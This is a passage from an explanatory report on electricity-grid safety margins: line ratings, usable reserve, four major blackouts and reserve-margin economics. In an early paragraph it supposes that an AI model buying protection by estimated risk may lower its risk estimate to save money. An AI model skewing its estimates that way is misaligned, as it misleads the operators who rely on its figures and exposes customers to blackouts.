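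Suppose the loss of two lines would cut off 1,000 MW for two hours, and customers lose $10,000 for each megawatt-hour they don't receive. If the chance of this event is 1 in 10 million in a calm hour, the expected loss is $2 an hour. In a storm that makes the event 1,000 times more likely, the expected loss is $2,000 an hour. Extra protection at $1,000 an hour would therefore be worth buying only in the storm. A fixed rule would buy it in both cases or in neither. The British provision for adverse weather roughly approximates a probabilistic rule, which would buy the protection only when the risk justified the cost.

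However, the probabilities are least certain for the rare, linked events that matter most. An operator that buys protection according to estimated risk can save money by lowering the estimate, and an AI model may do this without anyone intending it. Operators also cannot be sure what an interruption costs, since that depends on who loses power and for how long. Total risk is harder to judge than any single risk, because an action that reduces one risk may increase another.

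A list also has a legal advantage. Bell explains that the first British standard was meant to clarify when the operator had to act and when it merely could. After a blackout, investigators can check whether the operator had secured a listed event, but they would struggle to prove that it had misjudged a probability. It is sensible to keep the list as a minimum and use probabilities to add events or tighten limits. Using them to remove events needs much stronger evidence, because operators usually assume that the risk outside the list is small and seldom calculate it.

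### Line ratings and hidden caution

N-1 takes each line's rating as given, but the rating contains a margin of its own. Current heats a wire, and a hot wire expands and sags until it may come close enough to something on the ground to short-circuit. Enough heat also weakens the metal permanently. At a steady temperature, the heat the wire gains from current and sunshine equals the heat it loses to the air and by radiation:

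*I*²*R* + sunshine = air cooling + radiation

Here *I* is the current and *R* is the wire's resistance per meter. The rating is the current that holds the wire exactly at its maximum temperature:

*I* = √((air cooling + radiation − sunshine) / *R*)

Take a large conductor with a maximum temperature of 100°C and a resistance of 0.0001 ohms per meter. In air at 40°C with a breeze of 0.6 meters per second, each meter loses about 80 watts to the air and 40 by radiation, and gains 20 from the sun. That leaves 100 watts for the current to supply, so the rating is √(100/0.0001), or 1,000 amperes. Other weather gives approximately these ratings:

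| Air temperature | Wind | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| 40°C | None | 775 amperes |
| 40°C | 0.6 m/s | 1,000 amperes |
| 20°C | 0.6 m/s | 1,165 amperes |
| 20°C | 2.4 m/s | 1,560 amperes |

A static rating applies one limit, here 1,000 amperes, all year or all season, based on a single set of assumptions. It is usually cautious, but the first row shows that conditions can be worse than it assumes. FERC's *Managing Transmission Line Ratings* (2022), known as Order 881, notes that a fixed temperature assumption understates a line's capacity on cool days and overstates it on days hotter than assumed, which can endanger the grid.

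The order requires ambient-adjusted ratings, which operators recalculate at least hourly from forecast air temperature and whether it is day or night, but not from changes in the wind. Dynamic ratings also use conditions such as wind and cloud, or measurements of the line's tension or sag. On a 20°C afternoon with a wind of 2.4 meters per second, the static rating is 1,000 amperes, the ambient-adjusted rating is 1,165 and the dynamic rating is 1,560. If the wind unexpectedly drops to 0.6 meters per second, a line loaded to its ambient-adjusted rating is still safe, because that rating does not assume the stronger wind. A line loaded to its dynamic rating is carrying 34% more than it can sustain, and it starts to overheat almost at once because it was already at its maximum temperature.

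Order 881 set a deadline of July 2025, but FERC has granted many extensions. PJM became the first regional operator to comply, on 4 March 2026. Utility Dive reported that month that the Southwest Power Pool, which covers much of the Great Plains, planned to comply on 1 September, New England's operator on 15 December and California's on 17 December. New York and MISO, the operator for much of the central United States, have until the end of 2028. MISO's independent market monitor estimated that the lack of temperature-adjusted and emergency ratings cost customers an additional half a billion dollars over 2023 and 2024, according to a document that FERC published in the extension case. Dynamic ratings remain voluntary. FERC declined to require them in Order 881, and in July 2024 it published an advance notice on the subject, which precedes a formal proposal.

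Rating lines from a live forecast instead of a fixed temperature assumption gives better protection on the hottest days. It gives less on most others, when operators use capacity that could have absorbed an unexpected flow from a neighboring grid. PJM uses one weather forecast for each of its 47 regions, so a bad forecast can also make the ratings of every line in a region too high at once. Under Order 881, the same temperature forecast adjusts the emergency ratings that operators use to check whether the surviving lines could carry the flow after a failure, so a forecast that is too low shrinks both the normal and emergency margins.

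CSIS describes AI models that estimate wind for individual spans of a line and produce ratings across a whole system without sensors on every line. This is much cheaper than installing sensors, but the hottest span limits the entire line, and a sheltered span in a valley may have far less wind than the model predicts. A reviewer should ask for measurements from the spans most likely to be hottest, and for a fallback rating that takes effect automatically when the data stop arriving. Order 881 lets operators use a temporary alternate rating when safety or reliability requires it, but requires them to post each use where other transmission companies can see it.

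### Reserve that counts and reserve that works

The register should record how much each margin can deliver during the event. For example, a plant producing 400 MW out of a possible 600 MW has 200 MW of headroom, but if it can increase its output by only 10 MW a minute, it can deliver just 50 MW of that within five minutes. A 300 MW plant that is switched off and needs an hour to start can deliver nothing in that time. A planner would count 500 MW of spare capacity across the two plants, but an operator with five minutes to correct an imbalance could use only 50 MW of it.

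Shukla, Regev and colleagues turned this distinction into a measure in *Dynamic Operational Reserve Margin Assessment from Risk-Constrained Unit Commitment States* (2026). For each running generator, they take the smaller of its headroom and the amount it can add in five minutes. They add up these amounts, subtract the reserve needed for forecast errors and for a sudden loss, and divide the remainder by demand. A negative result means the running plants can't respond quickly enough, however much capacity the grid has.

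They first applied the measure to a small 14-node test grid over one simulated day. Installed capacity exceeded demand throughout, but the five-minute margin turned negative around hours 13 to 15, when demand peaked. They had simplified the generators and added outages to produce the shortfall, so the result shows that the two measures can disagree, but not how often they do.

Their larger simulation used 462 generators with characteristics taken from PJM data. The five-minute margin stayed positive in all five scenarios but was at times far smaller than the installed margin. In the base scenario it averaged 25% of demand, but it was at or below 10% for about a third of the day and fell as low as 1.82%, a lower minimum than in any of the stress scenarios. When the researchers removed a generator, the scheduling program started other plants to replace it, and the average margin rose to 30%.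 Because the program adjusts for stress that is forecast, the thinnest margin may occur on a day that looks ordinary.

Even these figures are optimistic, because the larger simulation treats the whole grid as a single point with no lines to overload. On a real grid, reserve behind a congested line can't reach the shortage. A battery needs enough stored energy as well as speed. One that can deliver 100 MW but holds 25 MWh will be empty after 15 minutes at full output. The register should state how fast each reserve responds, how long it lasts and where it can be delivered.

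### Four questions that separate waste from protection

If nobody can name the event a margin covers after checking the limits, the rules and the habits of the control room, the margin is probably waste. The search matters because the staff who kept Plant B running might not have been able to name the event it covered. The party proposing the cut should do the search, because it gains the most if no event is found.

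A margin may not work in the event it is meant to cover. Reserve that responds too slowly gives no protection, so removing it loses none. But the event was never covered, and the money saved may have to pay for something that does work, such as a faster battery.

Duplication is a fair reason to cut a margin only if the backup covers the same event, is large enough, and wouldn't fail from the same cause. The register also has to show that nobody has already used that backup to justify another cut. Otherwise, two teams whose margins cover the same event could each truthfully call their own a duplicate and cut it, leaving the event uncovered.

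A margin is worth keeping when it costs less than the expected loss it avoids. Keeping Plant B on costs $4,000 an hour. If switching it off would expose the city to a blackout costing $20 million, the plant is worth running in any hour when it lowers the chance of that blackout by more than 1 in 5,000. On a mild night the reduction may be far smaller, and the operator could switch B off. When a storm is approaching it may be much larger, so the answer can change within a day. The calculation also has to use the cheapest way of covering the event. If a device that only controls voltage would do the same job for $500 an hour, running Plant B instead wastes $3,500 an hour, even when the protection is worth having.

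## What blackout investigations show about missing margins

To decide whether Plant B is worth $4,000 an hour, a reviewer needs to know how much it lowers the chance of a blackout, which nobody can measure on a grid that hasn't failed. Investigations of grids that did fail are the next best evidence. They run to hundreds of pages, mostly about equipment, but a reviewer can find the relevant parts by asking four questions. Which margin was supposed to cover this event? Did it work? If it was too small, what had reduced it? Would more of the same margin have changed the outcome?

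The four blackouts in this section show how a safety margin can exist on paper but be missing when the grid needs it. AI did not cause any of them, but an AI controller would rely on the same kinds of margin.

### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, continental Spain and Portugal lost all power. The blackout affected more than 50 million people and lasted up to 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in parts of Spain, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. ENTSO-E, the association of European system operators, set up a panel of 49 experts from operators and regulators, led by experts from Austria and Hungary, whose grids were unaffected. The panel's final report, published in March 2026 and summarized in ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), found no single cause. It described the blackout as Europe's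 most severe in more than 20 years and the first of its kind to result from excessive voltage.

Spain had plenty of power that day. It was exporting about 5 GW, and wholesale prices around midday were zero or negative, according to the Spanish government's June 2025 inquiry report. Owners had declared 7.4 GW of Spain's 24.6 GW of gas-fired plant unavailable. Most of the remaining 17 GW or so was idle.

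What the grid lacked was enough equipment absorbing reactive power. Much of the surplus reactive power came from the lines themselves. A line's net output of reactive power is roughly

*BV*² − *XI*²

where *V* is the voltage, *I* is the current, and *B* and *X* are constants of the line. Take a 100-kilometer line that produces 60 megavars at 400 kilovolts (kV). At a flow of 570 MW it also consumes about 60, so the two cancel out. At half that flow it consumes only 15, and the remaining 45 push the voltage up. A higher voltage then makes the line produce still more.

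In the half hour before the collapse, operators dealt with two episodes of oscillation, in which power swings back and forth between parts of a grid. Investigators traced the first, at 12:03, to power electronics in southern Spain. The second, at 12:19, was a familiar swing between the edges and the center of the European grid. Spanish and French operators damped the swings by cutting exports and reconnecting lines, but this left many lines more lightly loaded, so voltages rose.

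At 12:32, voltages were still below 420 kV. During the next minute, large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 MW, partly because of schedule changes, and voltages began to rise. Three groups of generators then disconnected within about 20 seconds. The voltages in the table come from the government inquiry.

| Time | Generation lost | Place | Voltage shortly before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW | Granada | 418 kV |
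| 12:33:16 | 727 MW | Badajoz | 430 to 435 kV |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW | Five provinces, including Seville | 438 kV at the Seville site |

Each plant that disconnected had been absorbing reactive power, and its loss also reduced the load on nearby lines. The voltage therefore rose further and more plants disconnected. At 12:33:19 the peninsula began to fall out of step with the rest of Europe, and two seconds later the alternating-current lines to France disconnected.

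The three losses totaled 2,010 MW, well within the 3,000 MW that continental Europe's fastest reserve has to cover. But that reserve replaces lost power and does not lower the voltage, so a reviewer who counted only megawatts would have wrongly considered this event covered.

### Why the protection against high voltage failed

A grid needs some room between the highest voltage its operator allows and the voltage at which plants may disconnect. Portugal limited the voltage on its 400 kV grid to 420 kV. Spain's rules let the voltage reach 435 kV on occasion, but required plants to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on when they entered service. That left a margin of 5 kV at most. A 420 kV limit would have left 15 or 20 kV. The Spanish rule dates from 1998, according to the trade publication Digital Substation. In 2021 the system operator, Red Eléctrica, agreed with distribution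 companies to treat 420 kV as the top of the normal range and to coordinate their response when the voltage went higher, but the regulations did not include this agreement.

The first disconnection shows how even a wider gap can disappear locally. At Granada, Red Eléctrica measured 418 kV on the high-voltage side of a transformer just before the transformer disconnected. The owner's protection was on the other side, where the normal voltage is 220 kV, and was set to act at about 242 kV. At the transformer's standard ratio, 418 kV corresponds to only 230 kV on that side. The ratio is adjustable, and this transformer may have been slow to adjust it, but the owner could not supply the actual ratio setting. The government inquiry found the data consistent with a disconnection that came too early. A lower operating limit alone might not have prevented it.

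Operators also have to keep voltage within the limit. Three weeks later, a blackout in North Macedonia began with the grid running above its own 420 kV limit, a separate expert panel concluded (ENTSO-E, 2026). The high voltage disconnected every transformer between the country's 400 kV and 110 kV networks.

Wind and solar plants could have helped Spain limit the rise in voltage, but most of them ran at a fixed power factor, which keeps a plant's reactive power in a constant ratio to its output. At a power factor of 0.98, a plant absorbs about 0.2 megavars for each megawatt it produces. When such plants reduce their output by 500 MW, they absorb about 100 megavars less, even if the voltage is already rising. A plant that controls voltage would absorb more as the voltage rises. Spanish renewable plants had been technically capable of this for years, according to the government inquiry, but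 the rules neither required nor allowed it, so Spain couldn't use a margin it had largely paid for. In June 2025, the energy regulator, the CNMC, approved a procedure that lets renewable plants control voltage.

That left the conventional plants to control voltage. Red Eléctrica scheduled ten of them for this purpose on 28 April, three nuclear and seven gas-fired. One of the two in the southwest broke down at 7:47 p.m. the evening before. Red Eléctrica kept another unit running from midnight to 2 a.m. to support the voltage in Andalusia, but scheduled no replacement for the middle of the day. After the oscillations, it called on an additional plant in the south, but that plant needed an hour and a half to start, and the grid collapsed before it was ready.

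The remaining nine were fewer than Red Eléctrica had scheduled in previous weeks and months. EPRI, an American power-industry research institute, described the number of large voltage-controlling generators online that day as the lowest in recent years. The underlying cause was similar to that in the Plant B case. When gas plants ran to sell electricity, they also controlled voltage. On a spring day with prices at or below zero, they had no commercial reason to run, so the operator had to request each one and customers had to pay for it. This doesn't prove that Red Eléctrica kept the number low to save money, because it could also have honestly underestimated the need.

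The plants that did run absorbed too little reactive power. Spanish rules required each conventional plant to match its reactive-power target at least 75% of the time. ENTSO-E's panel found that several fell short and faced no financial consequence. It also found that the rules did not specify how a plant should respond to rapid changes. Even full compliance would have been weak protection, because if nine plants each meet their target 75% of the time, independently of one another, all nine meet it together only 7.5% of the time. At least one plant could have absorbed more, since during a high-voltage episode on 22 April it had absorbed more than three times as much reactive power as it did at any point in the minute from 12:32 on the day of the blackout.

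Red Eléctrica also had shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power when staff switch them on. At 12:32 about 58% of their capacity was on. Staff had switched some reactors off minutes earlier because the oscillations were pulling the voltage down, and had begun to switch them back on. They had no time to switch on the rest, because the grid lost step with Europe only 22 seconds after the first large disconnection. A register that listed the other 42% as spare capacity would have been accurate only for an event slow enough for people to handle.

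The final safeguard was automatic load shedding, which disconnects customers when the frequency falls. It worked as intended, but it was designed for a shortage of generation. According to the German think tank Agora Energiewende, disconnecting customers further reduced the load on the lines, which raised the voltage even more. The government inquiry considered this effect probable. At 12:33:23, after the last stage of load shedding, some voltages were still more than 20% above normal.

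The panel's simulations indicate that a larger reactive-power margin could have prevented the cascade. The UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* quotes the finding that more inertia would not have kept the peninsula synchronized with the European grid. Red Eléctrica concluded from its own simulations, in *Incidente 28 abril 2025 Informe del Operador del Sistema*, that running the direct-current link to France in a different mode would not have prevented the collapse either.

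The Citizen's *‘Perfect storm’ behind 2025 Iberia blackout* (2026) reported that the blackout also raised doubts about Spain's dependence on renewables and its plan to close its nuclear plants. UKERC rejects the claim that too much renewable energy was the cause. The evidence mostly supports UKERC, but renewables had displaced the plants that used to control voltage before anyone required renewables to control it instead.

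### The cost of caution, and the dispute over blame

Since 30 April 2025 Red Eléctrica has operated the grid more cautiously, mainly by keeping more gas plants running to control voltage. Customers pay the extra cost, which Spanish sources estimated at hundreds of millions of euros in the first year, though the figure depends on how many of those plants would have run anyway. Much of this expense should be temporary, because renewable plants and automatic reactors can control voltage without burning gas.

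*La CNMC castiga a Red Eléctrica por disparar el uso de gas* (Economía Digital, November 2026) reported that Spain's regulator, the CNMC, had cut Red Eléctrica's incentive payment for operating the grid in 2025, the year of the blackout, by 84%. It did so because the use of gas to stabilize the grid had risen steeply and the operator had made errors in its forecasts. A regulator should object to waste, but cutting the payment when the operator buys more protection also gives it a reason to buy less.

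The parties still disagree about who was responsible. Red Eléctrica (2025) blamed plants that disconnected when they shouldn't have and others that broke the voltage-control rule. It said it had scheduled plants assuming they would all comply. The government inquiry also faulted generators, but concluded that the grid had too little voltage control and that the operator had not replaced the missing plant. The regulator, CNMC, maintained in its *Informe de recomendaciones y medidas propuestas a raíz del incidente eléctrico* (2026) that the system had the rules and mechanisms it needed to guarantee supply. CNMC has an interest in that conclusion because it has been responsible for many of the operating procedures since 2019. ENTSO-E's panel left liability to the national authorities.

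The CNMC also decides the penalties. By early December 2026 it had calculated the first fines, for minor infringements, according to El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026). Only three cases, against Red Eléctrica's parent company Redeia, the utility Iberdrola and one other company, were in the most serious category. The regulator expects to close about fifty cases in March 2027 and is leaving Red Eléctrica's until last, according to Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026).

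A reviewer can draw lessons before the verdict because the accounts are more compatible than they seem. If plants delivered less than the rules required, the grid's real margin was smaller than Red Eléctrica had calculated. Red Eléctrica could have found the shortfall by comparing what it assumed plants would deliver with measurements from ordinary days. A margin register should therefore record both what plants must deliver and what they have actually delivered.

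### Britain, 9 August 2019

Just before 5 p.m. on 9 August 2019, lightning struck a transmission line north of London. Protection equipment cleared the fault in about a tenth of a second. The system operator was holding enough fast reserve to cover the loss of 1,000 MW, the largest single loss the British standard required it to secure against at the time.

The losses were larger. According to the operator's report to Ofgem, the Hornsea offshore wind farm cut its output by 737 MW because its control software reacted badly to the voltage disturbance. A steam turbine at the Little Barford gas plant shut down, removing another 244 MW. About 500 MW of small generators also disconnected, some because they wrongly detected that they were cut off from the grid when the fault occurred, and others in response to how fast the frequency was falling.

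At that point the grid had lost almost 1,500 MW, and the reserve still stopped the frequency from falling below about 49.1 hertz. Then a gas turbine at Little Barford shut down, removing another 210 MW. The frequency fell to 48.8 hertz, and relays automatically disconnected about 1.1 million customers. Distribution companies restored their supply within 45 minutes. Railway disruption lasted much longer, because some trains had shut themselves down at 49 hertz and needed a technician to restart them.

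In this case the margin met the rule, and most of it worked, although some providers delivered less than they had promised. But the list of events it was meant to cover treated the loss of the largest unit as the worst case and left out the small generators that the same lightning strike could disconnect. Several hundred more megawatts of fast reserve would probably have kept every customer connected. So would less sensitive settings on the small generators, and an industry program to change those settings was already under way. Britain later revised how it decides how much reserve and inertia to hold.

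### North America, 14 August 2003

The blackout that cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada on 14 August 2003 developed slowly enough that people could have stopped it. A joint US-Canadian task force traced its start to northern Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy ran the grid. At 14:14 the alarm software in FirstEnergy's control room failed. The operators got no warning of the failure, so they took the lack of alarms on their screens to mean that nothing was wrong.

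Between 15:05 and 15:41, three major lines sagged into trees and disconnected. They were carrying about 44%, 88% and 93% of their ratings, so each appeared to have spare capacity. But a rating assumes a certain clearance beneath the wire, and FirstEnergy had let trees grow into that space, which no forecast of temperature or wind would have revealed.

After the first line failed, the N-1 criterion required FirstEnergy to readjust the grid so that it could withstand the next failure, but its operators didn't know the line had failed. MISO, the regional organization that was supposed to provide a second check, had trouble with its monitoring tool. The tool lacked current data on a line outside MISO's area, and an analyst who had worked on the problem had forgotten to switch automatic updates back on.

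The task force concluded that disconnecting 1,500 MW of customer demand around Cleveland and Akron before another important line failed at 16:05 could have prevented the wider blackout. Operators had about 25 minutes to make that decision after the third line failed. More generating reserve elsewhere would have made little difference, because the operators would not have known they needed it. A control room that relies on an AI tool has the same weakness if staff cannot tell when the tool has stopped updating.

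### Texas, February 2021

For the winter of 2020–21, ERCOT expected to have about 82,500 MW of capacity to meet a forecast peak of 57,700 MW, a reserve margin of 43%. During a severe cold spell in February, an average of 34,000 MW was unavailable for more than two days, according to the joint FERC-NERC investigation. ERCOT ordered utilities to disconnect up to 20,000 MW of customers. More than 4.5 million homes and businesses lost power, some for days, and Texas attributed 246 deaths to the storm.

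Planners had set the reserve margin as if plant failures were mostly unrelated. If 100 plants of equal size each had an independent 5% chance of failing on a given day, about five would be out on a typical day, and more than 15 almost never. In Texas, about 41% of total capacity was missing because the cold caused many failures together. It froze equipment at power stations and gas wells, and the resulting gas shortage stopped plants that had not frozen. Some emergency power cuts hit gas facilities, which reduced the fuel supply further.

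More plants of the same kind would have helped only a little. If 41% of the new capacity had also failed, Texas would have needed about 34,000 MW of extra plant to meet the 20,000 MW of demand it cut off. Even that estimate is low, since new gas plants would have competed for the same scarce fuel. Insulating and heating the existing equipment would have been far cheaper. Federal investigators had recommended such measures after a similar cold spell in 2011, but Texas required them only after the 2021 disaster. ERCOT also began to buy more operating reserve, which has its own costs.

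### Where more of the same reserve would have helped

| | Margin on paper | What happened to it | Why it was thin | Would more of the same have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iberia, 2025 | Fast reserve for a 3,000 MW loss; ten plants scheduled to control voltage | The reserve could not lower the voltage; nine plants ran and absorbed too little | Few conventional plants running, renewables barred from controlling voltage, no penalty for poor delivery | More power reserve or inertia: no. More fast reactive power: yes |
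| Britain, 2019 | Fast reserve for a 1,000 MW loss | Mostly worked, but the loss was larger | The listed event left out linked failures | Yes |
| North America, 2003 | Unused line capacity and the N-1 criterion | Lines touched trees below their ratings; operators did not see it | Untrimmed trees and unnoticed software failures | Very little |
| Texas, 2021 | A 43% reserve margin | About 41% of capacity was unavailable | Equipment and fuel supply not protected against cold | Only in impractical amounts |

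Britain's is the only one of the four blackouts in which more of the reserve the operator was already counting on would clearly have kept customers connected. A blackout is therefore weak evidence that a grid needs more reserve in general. An operator that responds by buying more of the kinds of reserve it already has may spend a lot of money without fixing the actual weakness.

It would be equally wrong to cite these cases in favor of a cut, because a margin that would not have prevented one blackout may still help in another. More inertia would not have saved Iberia, where the grid collapsed because of a voltage problem that inertia does not protect against. In Britain, more inertia would have slowed the fall in frequency and kept some of the small generators connected.

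### Hindsight, and the days when nothing failed

The warnings before the 28 April blackout are easier to recognize in hindsight than they were at the time. The European scale for classifying grid incidents counts high voltage as a violation only if it lasts more than 30 seconds. In Spain the voltage was above 110% of normal for 16 seconds, so Spain recorded no formal voltage violation before the collapse, even though this was the worst European blackout in two decades. The oscillations didn't count as violations either, according to the section of the final report reproduced in the blog post *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026).

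A fairer test is whether a decision made sense given what people knew at the time. Staff disconnected reactors during the oscillations because voltages were low, which was fairly reasonable. The failure to replace the southwestern plant for midday is harder to defend, because Red Eléctrica had itself judged that it needed ten plants, two of them in that area, and it knew about the breakdown almost 17 hours before the collapse.

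Investigations are also a biased sample, because authorities seldom investigate days when nothing went wrong. Suppose a grid has four blackouts in ten years, and investigators find a thin margin in three of them. If the margin was thin on only 365 of the 3,650 days, blackouts were about 27 times as frequent on days with a thin margin as on other days (3 in 365 compared with 1 in 3,285). If it was thin on 2,700 days, blackouts were about equally frequent on both. The four reports would read the same in either case. EPRI's comparison with other days is valuable because it shows that the shortage of voltage-controlling plants on 28 April was unusual.

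Near misses can correct some of this bias. Companies told the government inquiry that voltages had been unstable on 31 January, 19 March, 22 April and 24 April 2025. On 22 April the voltage rose sharply and some equipment disconnected, but the conventional plants that investigators examined absorbed more reactive power as it rose, and the grid survived. Comparing that day with 28 April reveals more about what the plants contributed than either day alone. Rouco, Lobato and Echavarren note in their analysis of the collapse that Spain's most serious earlier incidents, in 1977, 1987 and 1994, also stopped short of a total blackout. The reasons they stopped short deserve as much study as the failures of 2025.

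pv magazine reported that missing fault records kept the panel from determining why some generators disconnected. Data on small solar installations came from two equipment manufacturers that volunteered it. The simulations of what might have prevented the blackout therefore rest partly on assumptions about plants whose behavior nobody recorded. They are strong evidence that voltage control was the central problem, but weaker evidence of how much more voltage control would have been enough.

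The panel recommended that operators investigate every unexpected disconnection during normal operation, so that they find wrong settings before a crisis. Before approving a cut, a reviewer can similarly ask for a list of every day in recent years when the margin was already at or below the proposed level, with a record of what went wrong on those days and what else was protecting the grid.

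## What the dispute over reserve margins shows about the price of protection

A list of thin days shows a reviewer how often a margin came close to failing, but not how much customers should pay for another 100 MW. Planners have worked on that question longer for the reserve margin, the capacity beyond forecast peak demand, than for any other margin. They have ways to count shortages, a price for them, and a formula that turns the two into a target, but they have disagreed about the result for half a century.

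### Counting shortages

A small hypothetical grid has ten generating units of 100 MW, each out of service 5% of the time, independently of the others. Demand reaches 800 MW every day and stays there for three hours. Eight units can meet that peak, so the grid runs short only when three or more are out at once. The chance of that is 1.15% on any day, which gives the grid a loss of load expectation (LOLE) of about 4.2 days a year.

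A day when the grid is short by 1 MW counts as much toward LOLE as a day when it is short by 400 MW. Expected unserved energy accounts for the size of the shortfall, since it is the average number of megawatt-hours a year that customers want and the grid cannot supply.

| Fleet | Reserve margin | LOLE (days a year) | Expected unserved energy (MWh a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 units | 25% | 4.2 | 1,380 |
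| 11 units | 37.5% | 0.57 | 183 |
| 12 units | 50% | 0.07 | 21 |
| 12 units, with a cold spell every two years | 50% | 0.57 | 366 |

The usual North American standard is 0.1 days a year, so without the cold spell this grid needs twelve units. A grid ten times larger, with units of the same size, would need 93, a margin of only 16%, because failures average out over a large fleet. A percentage reserve margin therefore means little unless you know the size of the grid.

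The last row adds a one-day cold spell every two years that disables half the fleet. At most six units remain, so the grid is certain to run short, and LOLE rises by 0.5 days a year, five times the standard of 0.1. The twelve-unit grid now has the same LOLE as the eleven-unit grid without the cold spell, but twice the unserved energy, because the average shortage is 230 MW on a cold day and about 110 MW otherwise. To bring LOLE back to 0.1 with more units of the same kind, the grid would need about 18 units, with a total capacity more than double its peak demand. Texas had this problem in 2021, despite a 43% reserve margin on paper.

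A shortage in one of these calculations doesn't always mean a power cut. The UK government's *Annex C reliability standard methodology* says operators would manage the vast majority of such shortages without significantly affecting consumers. Planners also disagree about when a shortage begins. According to *The Economics of Resource Adequacy Planning* (Carden, Wintermantel and Pfeifenberger, 2011), some models record one as soon as the operating reserve falls below the required level, and others only when the operator disconnects customers.

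### A price for each shortage

Planners compare shortages with the cost of power stations by using the value of lost load (VoLL), the estimated cost to customers of each megawatt-hour they wanted but did not get. The estimate usually comes from surveys that ask customers what an interruption would cost them.

Suppose one more megawatt of capacity costs *C* a year, after subtracting what it earns by selling energy. In every hour of shortage, it supplies one megawatt-hour that customers would otherwise have lost. If the grid is short for *H* hours a year, the extra megawatt avoids losses of *H* × VoLL, and it is worth adding as long as that exceeds *C*. Each addition reduces *H*, so the planner should stop when

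*H* = *C* / VoLL

For example, if capacity costs $100,000 per megawatt a year and the value of lost load (VoLL) is $20,000 per megawatt-hour, the best number of shortage hours is five a year. If there are fewer, customers pay more for the extra protection than the avoided shortages would have cost them.

At those prices, each 100 MW unit in the small grid costs $10 million a year. The eleventh unit avoids about 1,200 MWh of unserved energy, worth $24 million, more than twice its cost. The 0.1 standard also requires a twelfth unit, which avoids only about 160 MWh, worth $3.2 million, and would be worth buying only if VoLL were above about $62,000 per MWh.

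The formula can also compare different kinds of protection. With twelve units, the cold spell causes an average of 345 MWh of unserved energy a year, a loss of $6.9 million. A thirteenth unit costs $10 million and avoids less than $2 million of losses, because it has an even chance of freezing with the others. Protecting the existing units against cold would be worth up to $6.9 million a year. A planner who looked only at the reserve margin would see no value in cold protection, because it adds no capacity.

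Britain's standard, an LOLE of three hours a year, follows the same reasoning. The UK government assumed a VoLL of £17,000 per megawatt-hour, so three hours is the right standard if new capacity costs about £51,000 per megawatt a year, or £51 per kilowatt. At £75 per kilowatt, the price cap for the capacity auctions whose terms the government set in July 2026, the same formula would allow 4.4 hours. CMS's *Capacity Market reset* reports that the government kept the three-hour standard for those auctions. The formula allows more hours of shortage as capacity becomes more expensive, and few ministers would want to announce such an increase.

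Officials may not be following the standard closely anyway. The Panel of Technical Experts (2026), which reviews the British operator's capacity recommendations for the government, found that the operator had made an ad hoc adjustment to match the previous year's level of reliability. The panel suggested that the government consider realigning or reinterpreting the standard to fit the appetite for risk shown by the targets actually set. To judge how much protection a country buys, a reviewer should therefore check how much capacity it purchases as well as what the standard requires.

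### One day in ten years

The 0.1 standard is usually called "one day in ten years", and nobody seems to have derived it from costs. Carden and colleagues traced references to it to articles from the 1940s by the engineer Calabrese. The only justification they found was that it roughly matched the reliability customers were used to.

Planners disagree about what the one-day-in-ten-years standard means. Most read it as one shortage event in ten years, however short. Others read it as 24 hours of shortage in ten years, or 2.4 hours a year. For a grid with about 40,000 MW of capacity, Carden and colleagues found that the first reading required a reserve margin of 14.5% and the second only 10%. If each shortage cuts off 5% of demand, the average customer would lose power for about one minute a year under the first reading and seven under the second. Faults on local distribution lines, which no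 reserve margin can prevent, left the average American customer without power for about 150 minutes a year at the time.

The economist Michael Telson argued in *The Economics of Alternative Levels of Reliability for Electric Power Generation Systems* (1975) that utilities were buying more reliability than their customers' losses justified. The most detailed later test is a 2013 study for FERC by two consultancies, the Brattle Group and Astrapé. They simulated a realistic but invented grid of 50,000 MW with three neighbors. Pfeifenberger, Newell and Spees (2014), in *Energy and Capacity Markets*, give the results:

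| Standard | Reserve margin required |
|---|---|
| One event in ten years | 15.2% |
| 2.4 hours a year | 8.2% |
| Lowest cost to the grid's own customers | 10.3% |
| Lowest cost to society | 7.9% |

The usual standard required about five percentage points (roughly 2,500 MW) more capacity than the cheapest option for customers. Pfeifenberger (2019) later estimated in *Capacity Markets and Wholesale Market Outcomes* that the standard implies a value of lost load (VoLL) about ten times the real economic cost of outages.

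The Brattle Group's *Report by Brattle Economists Reveals Significant Variations in Resource Adequacy Requirements* explains that total costs hardly change over a wide range of margins, so the excess costs less than it appears to. Customers pay for shortages and expensive emergency power when the margin is thin, and for idle plants when it is thick. In a separate study for Texas, the same group estimated that the market would settle at a margin of 11.5%. Raising it to the 14.1% required by the one-in-ten standard would cost customers about $400 million a year, or 1% of their bills, and reduce shortages from one every three years to one every ten. Cutting a few points from a reserve margin near the optimum will therefore save much less than the cost of the plants removed, because new shortages and higher prices offset most of the savings.

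The calculated target also depends heavily on the analyst's inputs. When Carden and colleagues scaled five different years of demand to the same peak and the same annual total, the margin needed for one-in-ten ranged from 8 to 14%. In the Texas study, treating the severe weather of 2011 as a one-in-fifteen-year event instead of one-in-a-hundred raised the one-in-ten requirement from 14.1 to 16.1%. By contrast, when the FERC study varied VoLL from $3,750 to $15,000, the cheapest margin moved only between 10.0 and 11.6%. The choice of weather years can matter more than VoLL but attracts less attention, as people argue about VoLL because it puts a price on their discomfort. If an operator presents a new forecasting model that lowers the required margin by three percentage points, the reviewer should first ask for the old and new calculations with the same weather, the same neighbors and the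 same definition of a shortage.

### What the simple formula leaves out

The formula treats a loss of $8 billion once in a hundred years as equal to a loss of $80 million every year, but most customers and politicians don't. Carden and colleagues ran 112,000 simulated years for each reserve margin on their 40,000 MW grid, and average costs were lowest at 12%. At that margin, there was a 1% chance that shortages and emergency power would cost more than $1.3 billion in a year, and the worst simulated year cost $8.3 billion. At a 15% margin, that threshold fell to $359 million and the worst year to $4 billion. The extra capacity cost about $110 million a year, which raised bills by less than 1%. When the researchers minimized the cost of a one-in-twenty bad year instead of the average, 15% became the best margin. They acknowledge that any such adjustment is subjective.

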